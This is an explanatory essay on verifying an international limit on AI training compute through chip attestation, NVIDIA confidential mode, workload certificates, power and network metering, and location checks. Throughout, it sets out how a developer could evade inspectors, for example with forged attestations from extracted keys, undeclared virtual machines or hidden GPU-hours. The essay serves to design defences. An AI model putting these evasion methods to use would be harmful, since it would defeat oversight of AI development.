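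Suppose the developer has registered 1,000 accelerators, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The agreed limit for one training run is 10²⁴ operations, as before. The developer declares three separate runs of 8 × 10²³ operations, each lasting a little over nine days. Instead of carrying out these runs, the developer uses the accelerators for the same 28 days to train a single model with 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit.

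With keys from its own processors, the developer can sign a complete record for each fictitious run. An inspector would then have to compare the record with evidence that does not depend on those keys:

| Entry | What the developer could enter | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The hash of the approved training program | Recomputation with that program |
| Data | The hash of a harmless dataset that the developer really holds | Recomputation with that dataset |
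| Duration | Any dates, with the inspector's challenges answered on time | The site's power use |
| Operations | 8 × 10²³ for each run | Power use and the number of registered chips |
| Final weights | The hash of any model file the developer has | Recomputation |

The number of registered chips limits what the developer can plausibly claim. If *N* accelerators each perform *r* operations a second for *t* seconds, the declared operations *C* cannot exceed their combined capacity:

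$$C \leq N \times r \times t$$

Here 1,000 accelerators working for 2.4 × 10⁶ seconds could perform exactly 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, the sum of the three declared runs, so the record passes. Power use would be too low if a developer claimed work on idle machines, but these machines were busy throughout. A simple electricity record would look much the same for one long run as for three short ones.

Recomputation, in which the inspector reruns part of the declared work, is harder to satisfy. The developer must have given the inspector commitments to the model's intermediate states during the run. The inspector could then choose a stretch, start from one state and check whether the approved program and data lead to the next. Invented states would fail this check, and the developer could produce correct ones only by doing the training.

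A more careful developer might carry out one of the three declared runs honestly and spend the other eighteen and a half days on the forbidden model. That model would still receive 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the limit. An inspector who recomputed part of one run, picked at random, would have a one-in-three chance of picking the honest one and finding nothing wrong, so the inspector would need to sample all three.

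### Lists of admitted chips

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network, for example, stopped accepting new machines and made a list of known ones. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's protections would prevent a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's trusted execution environment.

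Like Rezabek and colleagues, Sakurai proposes that organisations list their processors by unique identifier, but in Sakurai's version each entry is a signed certificate that a relying party can check in a few milliseconds. This works because the maker's certificate links a stolen key to the processor it came from. A thief who has opened a server at home can forge a report, but that server's processor is not on the list, so a relying party can reject the report.

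Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. In verification, the prover has this access because it owns every processor on the list. The inspector cannot tell from the list whether the prover has extracted their keys.

A list does make large-scale deception more laborious. If the 1,000 accelerators in the example sit eight to a server, there are 125 servers. The developer could sign reports for all of them with one stolen key if there were no list, but would need 125 keys if there were a list and a check that each server uses its own identity. At fifteen minutes per key, one team could extract them in about 31 hours. A list therefore limits how many machines a prover can invent and gives the inspector a number for the capacity calculation, but only if someone other than the prover draws it up.

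### Revocation and key renewal

A maker can revoke a compromised key so that relying parties reject its signatures, but only if somebody learns of the theft. Sakurai points out that a company that reports a compromise to the maker may have to wait for the revocation to take effect, and so lets the company cancel its own certificates at once. Both methods rely on the company to report the problem, which a prover that has deliberately taken keys from its own processors will not do.

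An inspector might still notice if the same processor appeared to be doing two incompatible things at once, but a careful prover would avoid this by keeping each processor's forged reports consistent. The patch level would not reveal the attack either, because TEE.fail worked on a machine with the highest rating. The inspector could refuse every vulnerable processor model, but this would rule out Intel's whole range of TDX servers at the time of the disclosure, and so most of the attestation intended for use in a treaty.

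Renewing keys has a similar limit. Intel's processors allow a factory reset that gives a machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. This helps when a server passes from an untrusted owner to a trusted one, because keys stolen earlier don't match the new identity. But a prover that keeps the server can extract the new key. Renewal would help more if inspectors watched the reset and then sealed the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, but the guarantee would then depend on the seal.

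### Binding a GPU to its host

NVIDIA could prevent the kind of borrowing Chuang and colleagues demonstrated by making each GPU's attestation identify the virtual machine the GPU serves. A report taken from another computer would then identify the wrong virtual machine. Combined with lists of approved processors and GPUs, this would stop a prover from using one approved GPU to produce attestations for many GPUs.

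Binding an attestation to its connection is hard to get right even between a client and an ordinary server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways to do this. None prevented relaying, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

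A bound GPU report would also inherit any weakness in the host's identity. If the prover holds the host's signing key, it can pair a genuine GPU with unprotected software that claims to be the approved virtual machine. The inspector would know that this GPU was attached to a machine using that identity, but not which program was giving it work.

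## NVIDIA's confidential mode: attested chips that can also run unattested work

Even a GPU report bound to the right virtual machine would describe only one moment. An inspector also needs to know what the GPU did before and after, because NVIDIA's protections are optional. In confidential mode, the GPU encrypts its links to the rest of the computer and can attest to its state, but it also runs as an ordinary accelerator with the mode off. NVIDIA introduced the mode in 2023 on the Hopper-generation H100 and has kept it in the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

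### How the mode works

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential mode but few technical details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how the mode works on an H100. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by its closed-source software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

NVIDIA's GPUs have several small processors that handle security alongside the arithmetic units. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and negotiates encryption keys. A security engine called SEC2 appears to set up a protected region of the GPU's memory, switch the GPU into confidential mode and generate its attestation reports. Some of this is inference. NVIDIA's patents assign the mode switch and the reports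 to SEC2, but a company talk assigned them to the Foundation Security Processor. The difference hardly matters to a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but an inspector who wanted to examine the part of the chip that signs the reports would first have to find out which part that was.

In confidential mode, the GPU sets up an encrypted session with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor agree on a master secret, then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send a model's weights, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in ordinary shared memory. The GPU then fetches them and decrypts them inside its protected region. Both sides count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a resent message fails to decrypt.

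The mode also blocks most of the controls a server's administrator would normally use to inspect or adjust a GPU. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers from the host, 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what each does. They also found that the driver encrypts the content of its management commands but not all the accompanying metadata, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They call this a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the rest of the metadata.

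The GPU's own report depends on a secret that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which a chain of certificates connects to NVIDIA's root. The report contains 64 measurement records, mostly hashes of firmware and configuration, together with the firmware and driver versions. A checking program confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of these certificates, then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. If both checks pass, the user can put the GPU into a ready state, in which it accepts programs.

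Those reference values cover NVIDIA's firmware and driver. The training program appears only in the measurement of the virtual machine, so an inspector needs both the GPU's report and the virtual machine's. The inspector also has to check each GPU's identity, since TEE.fail showed that a report from another computer could pass NVIDIA's checks.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first releases could protect only one GPU per virtual machine, and some recent papers still describe support for more as a future feature. Gu and colleagues, who presented their work at a 2026 conference, could test only one GPU because their machine did not support more.

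*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two newer arrangements for servers with eight GPUs. On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine uses all eight, but the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that data too, although the software for this arrived later than the chips. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, someone replied that it would come in an upcoming release, and a user then confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with full NVLink encryption. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had run training and inference (the use of a finished model) on eight B200s in confidential mode.

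According to VentureBeat, the Rubin generation goes further by encrypting every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack.

Hopper's unencrypted links are a weakness for an inspector, because a developer that altered the data in transit could make the GPUs compute something other than what the attested program specified. The links don't reveal anything new to a developer training its own model on its own data.

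A large training run also needs far more than eight GPUs. At eight per server, 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers, and each server needs at least one confidential virtual machine with its own attestation report. NVLink encryption does not protect traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid left out of their measurements.

### Who sets the mode

The server's owner decides whether confidential mode is on. A Lenovo Press setup guide gives the commands an administrator runs on the host to set the mode on each GPU. In data centres that manage their machines automatically, an administrator changes one label on a machine and NVIDIA's software applies the new setting, according to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*. The GPU stores the setting in a small attached memory chip, and it takes effect at the next reset.

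Switching GPUs between confidential and ordinary mode is routine. For their benchmarks, Asad and Grunseid ran all eight GPUs of one server in confidential mode, then in ordinary mode with the same disks.

A GPU's report describes its state when it signs. The contents that Gu and colleagues list don't include the hours the GPU has spent in either mode or anything that identifies its earlier workloads. NVIDIA also designed the reset to delete the session keys and wipe the protected memory before anyone else can use the GPU, which removes other traces of past use. After the GPU signs a report, the owner can shut down the virtual machine, reset the GPU, turn confidential mode off and start different work, and the report will still be genuine.

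The owner's ability to run the GPU with confidential mode off is harmless to a cloud customer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", done before the customer hands over any secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model. If the mode is off, the customer withholds the key and loses nothing. If the owner turns the mode off later, the reset erases the customer's data. Work the GPU did before the customer started using it doesn't matter to the customer.

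An inspector needs to know what a chip ran in the past, but the wipe that protects one customer's data from the next customer also erases the evidence of a forbidden training run. The developer can leave confidential mode off whenever it likes, because it needs no secret from the inspector.

### What 1 per cent adds up to

In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches the proposed treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ in about 116 days with 1 per cent of its capacity. More generally, if *N* GPUs each perform *r* operations a second, and a fraction *f* of their capacity goes undeclared, the time needed for *C* hidden operations is

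$$T = \frac{C}{f \times N \times r}$$

In the same data centre, other shares give very different times:

| Undeclared share | Equivalent number of GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 386 days |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 3% | 300 | 39 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 28 hours |

These figures assume each GPU sustains the full 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the hidden program achieved only 40 per cent of that, the 116 days would become about 290.

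The developer could take its 1 per cent by leaving 100 GPUs out of confidential mode for four months. It could instead run every GPU in ordinary mode for about 14 minutes a day, although restarting so often would waste much of that time. It could also attest honestly for months and then switch the whole building to ordinary mode for 28 hours, which an inspector who checked the site once a week could miss entirely.

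The data centre in the table could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so the threshold is roughly 0.3 per cent of its annual capacity. To rule out one forbidden run in that year, the inspector would need records that account for more than 99.7 per cent of that capacity.

A developer could also hide work without taking a GPU out of confidential mode. Gloria Z's undeclared second virtual machine fits a configuration that NVIDIA supports. According to its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA added support for running several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. A developer could assign seven GPUs to declared virtual machines and the eighth to an undeclared one. The eighth GPU could produce a valid report, but the inspector would not know to ask for it. Confidential mode would also hide the undeclared program from any monitoring software the inspector had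 placed on the host.

In these configurations, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine at a time. This helps the inspector, because an undeclared virtual machine must occupy a GPU that no declared one is using at that moment. To detect it, the inspector needs a complete list of the site's GPUs and a record of which approved program had each GPU in every hour, or why it was idle.

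### Removing the off switch

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only software with an approved signature. NVIDIA's GPUs already accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but that firmware supports both confidential and ordinary modes and lets the GPU run almost any program. A treaty would need firmware that has no ordinary mode and that the owner cannot replace with the old version.

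Baker and colleagues think a firmware update could probably make secure boot permanent on existing hardware that now lets owners disable it, but they note that vendors' earlier attempts left exploitable flaws. They also criticise AI chips for lacking a part dedicated to security, which would be simpler to protect than the broader-purpose system processor they say NVIDIA uses. If existing chips proved impossible to secure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

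Keeping the chip in confidential mode permanently would not prevent its owner from running an undeclared virtual machine, because such a machine can already run in that mode. The firmware would also have to record every job.

### Certificates that leave visible gaps

Baker and colleagues outline such a record, which they call a workload certificate. A developer loading a job declares whether the job is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights and data. System software that the developer cannot replace then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the GPUs repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the software can look for that pattern. The software can then sign a certificate connecting the code, the data and the result.

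Checking the declaration is difficult because a developer could, for example, send the weights of a forbidden model out of the cluster encoded in what looks like ordinary output, so the software has to examine activity inside the cluster as well. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. A developer could also connect GPUs that lack the certificate software to GPUs that have it. The compliant chips could guard against this by requiring credentials from every chip they work with, or the main processor could list all the participating chips in the certificate.

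Certificates are useful only if an inspector can tell when one is missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of its certificates that can only increase, for instance by burning tiny fuses. An undeclared virtual machine would raise the count like any other. If a GPU reported a signed count of 412 but the developer had handed over only 411 certificates, the inspector would know that one job was missing, though not what it was.

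Another possible counter would increase with every clock cycle that a chip runs without approved firmware. It would have to be large enough never to return to zero. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last nearly 300 years. An inspector could read it twice a year to learn how long the chip had run without approved firmware.

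GPUs contain performance counters that measure their activity in detail, and Gloria Z suggests using such counters to estimate how much AI work a chip has done. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables the counters in confidential mode because they could leak a customer's secrets. A separate developer mode turns them back on but is meant for tuning software. Verification might require NVIDIA to add a coarse counter that records total work without exposing individual operations.

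A verifier could also compare the GPU-hours covered by certificates with the total available. Over 30 days, 10,000 GPUs have 7.2 million GPU-hours available. If the certificates cover 7.128 million, the missing 72,000 hours are equivalent to 100 GPUs working all month. The developer would have to explain those hours or produce the missing certificates. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might run its chips faster than normal, fitting more work into each recorded hour than the record suggests.

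### Unbroken sessions and surprise questions

Chips without suitable permanent storage could keep their certificates in ordinary memory, as long as they never lost power. To check this, Baker and colleagues propose giving the system software a password at start-up and asking for it later. If the owner has restarted the machine, the password is gone.

NVIDIA's session keys could serve a similar purpose, because they disappear whenever someone resets the GPU. If an attested virtual machine still has its original session with a GPU, nobody can have reset that GPU and given it to another virtual machine since the session began. A start-up report followed by proof of an unbroken session would therefore cover the whole period between the two. This depends on the owner being unable to access the virtual machine's memory and keys, and TEE.fail showed that the owner may be able to.

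Machines also break down when their operator is following the rules, and each restart leaves a gap. If the inspector allowed every GPU 15 minutes a day for restarts, that allowance alone would come to just over 1 per cent of the site's capacity.

Randomly timed questions would avoid the need for an unbroken record. The inspector would pick a GPU and a moment at random, then demand a fresh report from the GPU and from the virtual machine using it. The deadline would have to be shorter than the time needed to stop hidden work, reset the GPU and load an approved program. If 1 per cent of GPU-hours are undeclared, the chance that *n* such questions all miss them is

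$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.99^n$$

After 300 questions, this falls to about 5 per cent. Spread over 116 days, 300 questions is fewer than three a day for the entire data centre.

This is harder than the calculation suggests, because a GPU that fails to answer may be broken rather than doing hidden work. If 2 per cent of the site's GPUs are usually out of service, a hidden 1 per cent won't stand out. Baker and colleagues also note that questioning GPUs remotely and promptly may be incompatible with keeping a sensitive cluster disconnected from outside networks.

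### Licences that expire

Under an expiring licence, each GPU would periodically send its certificates to the inspector and lose some of its functions if no confirmation came back in time. The developer could no longer ignore the inspector without stopping its own training.

The length of the licence limits how much hidden work can be done before renewal. The full data centre reaches the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, so a monthly licence would be far too long if every GPU could run hidden work at once. A daily licence would limit them to 8.64 × 10²³ operations, just below the threshold. Each GPU would also have to provide a complete set of certificates at each renewal, or the developer could continue the same hidden run the next day.

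Licences would let the inspector shut down a rival country's AI industry, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal. They also describe a milder version in which a few of the developer's own chips grant the licences while the inspector watches all communication with those chips. The inspector could then see every renewal and learn which GPUs were in use, but could not block renewals to force a shutdown.

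### Testing what is in memory

The checks described so far rely on the chip's own software or keys. Gloria Z suggests testing a GPU's memory directly. The inspector asks for a quick calculation on data that the developer says is loaded there, such as a declared model's weights. A GPU running a different model has to fetch the declared weights before it can answer.

The deadline depends on how fast data can reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second between the main processor and a B200 in confidential mode. At that speed, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes about ten seconds, so a one-second deadline would expose a GPU that had to load them first. The developer might still meet the deadline by copying the weights from a neighbouring GPU over NVLink, which is much faster.

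A small hidden program could also share memory with the declared model. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the declared workload occupied about 156 of the B200's 183 usable gigabytes, leaving 27 free. Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector could examine the rest by sending a cluster enough data to fill most of its memory and then asking for it back. Filling 183 gigabytes would take at least 18 seconds at the measured speed and would push out the declared work, so the inspector could not do it often.

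Memory challenges work best against a developer that has swapped one model for another. They would not reveal a developer using the declared model for undeclared requests.

### Power and network readings

Electricity meters do not depend on the GPU's signing key, and they can help check GPUs that the developer says are broken. A broken GPU should use little power, whereas a busy one uses hundreds of watts. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of a single B200 running a language model, average power ranged from 577 to 728 watts in ordinary mode and from 545 to 712 watts in confidential mode. A meter can therefore distinguish a busy GPU from an idle one, but the two ranges overlap too much for it to show reliably which mode the GPU is in.

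Hidden GPUs are much easier to detect with a meter on each server than with one meter for the whole building. If each GPU uses 700 watts, 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts and the hidden 100 use 70 kilowatts, which a building meter might miss among ordinary changes in load. On a server with eight GPUs, one hidden GPU accounts for an eighth of the GPU power. Metering every server would take 1,250 meters, and the inspector would have to seal them or otherwise stop the owner from tampering with them.

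A developer could avoid the mismatch by claiming that the hidden GPUs are busy with permitted work. The inspector then has to estimate how much computing that work should need. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that take longer than necessary, more power use than those jobs require, and detailed electrical patterns that do not match the jobs.

Confidential mode itself makes the expected duration harder to estimate. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent. A developer whose real slowdown was 10 per cent could claim 13 and free about 3 per cent of its GPU time for unattested work. According to the table above, that is enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 39 days.

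Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. With unmodified software, Asad and Grunseid saw one inference workload slow by up to 39 per cent in confidential mode. The GPU waited between steps, and its power fell from 687 to 543 watts. A developer could declare this slow software and fill the waiting time with hidden work, but that would probably raise the power again. A 3 per cent exaggeration would change the power much less, perhaps by no more than the difference between the two modes.

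Network readings could help distinguish training from inference. GPUs that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data at almost every step, whereas servers that answer users' questions independently have much less to exchange. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume or timing. If a developer says 13 servers are answering separate questions, it would need to explain regular bursts of heavy traffic among them.

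Larger racks will weaken this check. In today's eight-GPU servers, 100 hidden GPUs have to communicate across the data centre's network, where an inspector can meter their traffic. A Vera Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so the same 100 would fit in two racks, and most of their traffic could stay inside each rack.

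## Proof of Cloud and location checks: vouching for where a machine stands

An inspector has to find a server before attaching a meter to it, and an attestation report doesn't include the server's location. Blockchain networks faced this problem early because many let strangers join with their own hardware and handle other people's money. BuilderNet, for example, uses Intel's confidential virtual machines to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain without exposing them to the machines' operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets from such a machine and trade ahead of its users undetected.

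After the key extractions of 2025, the networks began to check who has custody of a machine as well as what it runs. Secret Network lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are there. Owners of machines elsewhere need to be on an approved list or win a network vote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls such a signed statement an endorsement. Ideally, an endorsement would establish both who has custody of the hardware and that nobody has tampered with it, but existing schemes are much better at establishing custody.

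### Witnesses at the machine

Secret Network and several other blockchain projects back an alliance called Proof of Cloud, which relies on human witnesses. zkVerify (2025), a company in the alliance, describes the ceremony for registering a machine. The witnesses send the machine random challenges, check its Intel attestation reports as they arrive, and hash the results to compare them. iExec's company guide to the scheme, *Proof of Cloud*, says several independent members must all approve a machine before its hardware identifier goes into a permanent public registry, tied to a location. Anyone who later receives a report with that identifier can look it up in the registry.

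The alliance was still small in December 2025, when zkVerify announced that a sixth machine would follow. When the essay on physical integrity appeared in 2026, outsiders could not yet query the registry, and two planned levels of stronger checking did not yet exist.

Another objection in the essay is that witnessing every processor does not scale. This is a bigger problem for a volunteer network than for a treaty body with a budget. If each server took ten minutes, the 1,250 servers of a 10,000-GPU data centre would take 208 hours, so five inspectors could finish in just over a working week.

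### Two chips that have to agree

Data Center Execution Assurance, described in a paper also called *Proof of Cloud* (2025), uses a second chip instead of the witnesses. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine starts. Cloud companies often give each virtual machine a software imitation, called a virtual TPM. The processor maker certifies the processor's signing key, and the data centre's operator certifies the TPM's. The processor and the TPM each sign a record of how the machine started. Some values appear in both records, so a relying party can compare them and reject the pair if they disagree.

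A cheat might run the virtual machine at home and forward the TPM's part of the exchange to a genuine machine in the cloud. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes four defences. The virtual machine contains a hash of the TPM key it should be paired with, so a signature from another machine's TPM does not match. Certain keys work only on a platform in the recorded start-up state. Fresh challenges prevent the reuse of old answers, and a time limit catches responses delayed by forwarding over a long distance.

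The design can also check the hypervisor, using an Intel feature that measures it as it starts. This check could be more useful to an inspector than the location evidence, because the hypervisor starts every virtual machine on a server, including undeclared ones, so an approved hypervisor could keep a complete list of them. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach assume that the processor and TPM are sound, and a prover has years to attack both.

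### A signed claim of ownership

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define it as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The signer is a cloud company, a fleet manager or the owner, not Intel. The statement includes the platform's instance identity, a number also found in the platform's attestation evidence. If the two numbers match and the relying party trusts the signer, it can add the owner's name to what it knows about the machine.

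The format adds only the owner's name. It has no field for a building or a city, so the relying party has to infer the location from the owner's reputation for keeping its machines in guarded data centres.

The endorsement can also remain valid after the facts change. It has an expiry date, but the format provides no way to cancel an individual endorsement early. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, although Intel's tool defaults to five years.

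Tools for creating and checking endorsements now exist. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum post by a moderator using the name Benny_Intel, announced the first release of Intel's generator, which could extract a platform's identity. In July 2026 Bronk and colleagues described a version that also builds and signs endorsements, and a second tool that checks them. Any hosting company could use these tools for its Intel machines. AMD had announced no equivalent when the essay on physical integrity appeared.

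### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon vouch for

Google's position has changed most. According to the essay, anyone could once download Google's published firmware, run it at home on an Intel machine, and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google's cloud. Google now offers a check that would expose such a report. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that customers take the processor's identifier from the Intel certificate in their report and look it up in a public registry of Google's machines. The entry gives the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Another field in the report contains a hash that identifies the customer's own virtual machine, so nobody can substitute a report from a different one.

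Flashbots, a developer of BuilderNet, has added this check to its verification software. It would prefer Intel's endorsement, which any hosting company can adopt, but Google's check, which covers only Intel machines, was ready to use. *Confidential VM attestation*, by Google Cloud, describes how signing works on Google's confidential virtual machines more generally. A virtual TPM that Google manages signs the report on the boot loader and kernel, and the AMD or Intel hardware signs the report on the hardware and firmware.

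Azure runs a layer of Microsoft's software between the processor and the customer's operating system. This layer provides a virtual TPM, and Microsoft certifies the TPM's key. The processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's layer, while the customer's start-up measurements come from the virtual TPM. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but according to the essay, outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

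Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers isolated environments called Nitro enclaves. AWS signs a single statement identifying the software and confirming that it runs on AWS. This is the easiest of the three to check, but it requires trusting AWS for everything, since Nitro does not encrypt memory and would not stop an AWS insider with physical access.

| | Who vouches that the machine is in the cloud | What links this to the processor | What the customer takes on trust |
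|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud (Intel machines) | Google, through its registry | The identifier in Intel's certificate | Google's records, guards and firmware |
| Azure | Microsoft, by certifying the virtual TPM's key | A field in the processor's report | Microsoft's software layer and guards |
| AWS Nitro | AWS, by signing the whole statement | AWS's signature alone | AWS |

### When the operator is the suspect

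Each of these arrangements depends on an honest data-centre operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say they trust the provider to guard the hardware and issue certificates correctly. They warn that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory.

A developer that owns its data centres would be endorsing its own machines. The signature would be valid and the owner's name correct, but the inspector would not learn what the developer's engineers had done to the processor. An endorsement of a server's main processor also would not establish where the server's GPUs were, unless the GPUs' reports were bound to that server.

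If the developer rents its machines, the operator is at least a separate company, which a domestic regulator could use. For example, if a developer claimed to have trained a model on Google's Intel machines but had used its own, the regulator could disprove the claim by checking Google's registry.

Under a treaty, both companies may be subject to the government suspected of breaking it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. The government uses these letters to demand records, and it can forbid recipients to disclose the demand. Demanding records is much less drastic than ordering a company to falsify a registry, but a government that had decided to break a treaty might go beyond its routine powers.

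The essay quotes a former Google engineer, Dionna Glaze, who argues that a cloud company would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, since a single whistleblower could ruin the business. The argument is weaker for a company hiding a state programme, because the government could prosecute the whistleblower and protect the company.

### Finding another witness

Intel's format would let an inspector vouch for where a machine is. The signer does not have to own the machine, and each relying party decides whose signatures to accept, so a treaty body could sign endorsements for a developer's machines.

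The auditor first has to find out which machine an identifier belongs to. *Proof of Presence Endorsement* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of a router at 151 Front Street in Toronto. Other routers of that model look exactly the same, so an auditor standing in front of the cabinet cannot tell which one holds a given key. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) proposes that the auditor connect to the device directly, for instance by USB cable, and have it identify itself cryptographically. That draft has expired. Its successor, *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), concerns a standard way to record conclusions about location.

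A dishonest owner could make the device on the end of the cable relay the inspector's challenge to another machine. To prevent this, the inspector would have to disconnect the device from every network first, or set a response deadline too short for a relay.

The machine stays with its owner after the inspector's visit. Unless the inspector had sealed the server, the owner's engineers could open it the next day and take its key, and the endorsement would still be valid.

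A neutral host in a third country would restore the cloud's division of roles, because neither the developer nor the inspector would guard the machines. But few governments would send abroad the machines that train their best models, and the host would answer to its own government. A neutral site is easier to imagine for small jobs, such as repeating part of a training run. According to the essay on physical integrity, if several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, but every extra operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak.

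A rival state has the strongest motive to look carefully. It also has a motive to steal the developer's models, so it could not host the machines, and it might refuse to endorse honest ones. It could instead join a panel of witnesses who must all sign, as in the Proof of Cloud alliance. Suppose there are three witnesses, each with a 20 per cent chance of endorsing a bad machine and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a good one. If they act independently,

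$$P(\text{bad machine endorsed}) = 0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

$$P(\text{good machine refused}) = 1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

If two signatures were enough, unfair refusals would fall to about 0.7 per cent, but bad endorsements would rise to about 10 per cent. Both pairs of figures would be wrong if the witnesses shared a government.

 

### Timing the answer

Signal delay offers evidence of location without a witness in the building. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

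$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the answering device within 150 kilometres. The owner can make the device seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. With several landmarks, the inspector can draw a circle around each and look for the device where the circles overlap.

Flashbots' *TEE engineering Part 1* suggests a version for the cloud. A protected program contacts the cloud company's own website and times the reply with the processor's cycle counter. A fast enough reply must have come from the same data centre.

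*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The paper rates the software version as achievable in the near term.

Real measurements locate a chip less precisely than the formula would in theory, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes ten milliseconds, that adds 1,500 kilometres to the radius. The inspector could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner with a copy of the key might sign in one millisecond on a faster computer. The nine milliseconds saved would allow that computer to be 1,350 kilometres farther away than it appeared.

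Even a perfect one-millisecond result only narrows a chip's location to a circle of about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. That can often show which country the chip is in, but not which building it is in or who has opened the server.

The result also holds only if the key has never left the chip, because the exchange locates the key, not the chip. An owner who had extracted the key could put copies on small computers near the landmarks and keep the chip anywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern because a relay cannot outrun light, but that reasoning does not cover copied keys, which need no relay. TEE.fail makes key copying a practical worry for Intel processors, though its researchers borrowed an NVIDIA GPU's attestation and did not extract the GPU's own key. For now, an answer signed by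 the GPU would be better evidence than one signed by its host.

### Location checks for exported chips

Interest in these checks comes largely from US efforts to stop the smuggling of AI chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA described optional software that data centre owners could install to estimate a GPU's location from how long it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Smugglers presumably would not install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would instead require location verification on advanced chips before export.

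A stricter proposal, which Brass and Aarne call region locking, would disable some of a chip's functions if the chip could not verify its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the main objection is likely to be political, as with expiring licences.

A treaty would need a different arrangement, because relying on NVIDIA's servers would leave an American company to vouch for the location of chips in China, and an export rule would not cover chips in American data centres. Each side would need landmarks it trusted near the other's sites, perhaps in embassies and consulates where the distances allowed. The landmarks could test whether registered chips were roughly where their owner had declared them. They could not find unregistered chips, because they would have no key to challenge.

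## From game consoles to state laboratories: hardware attacked by its owner

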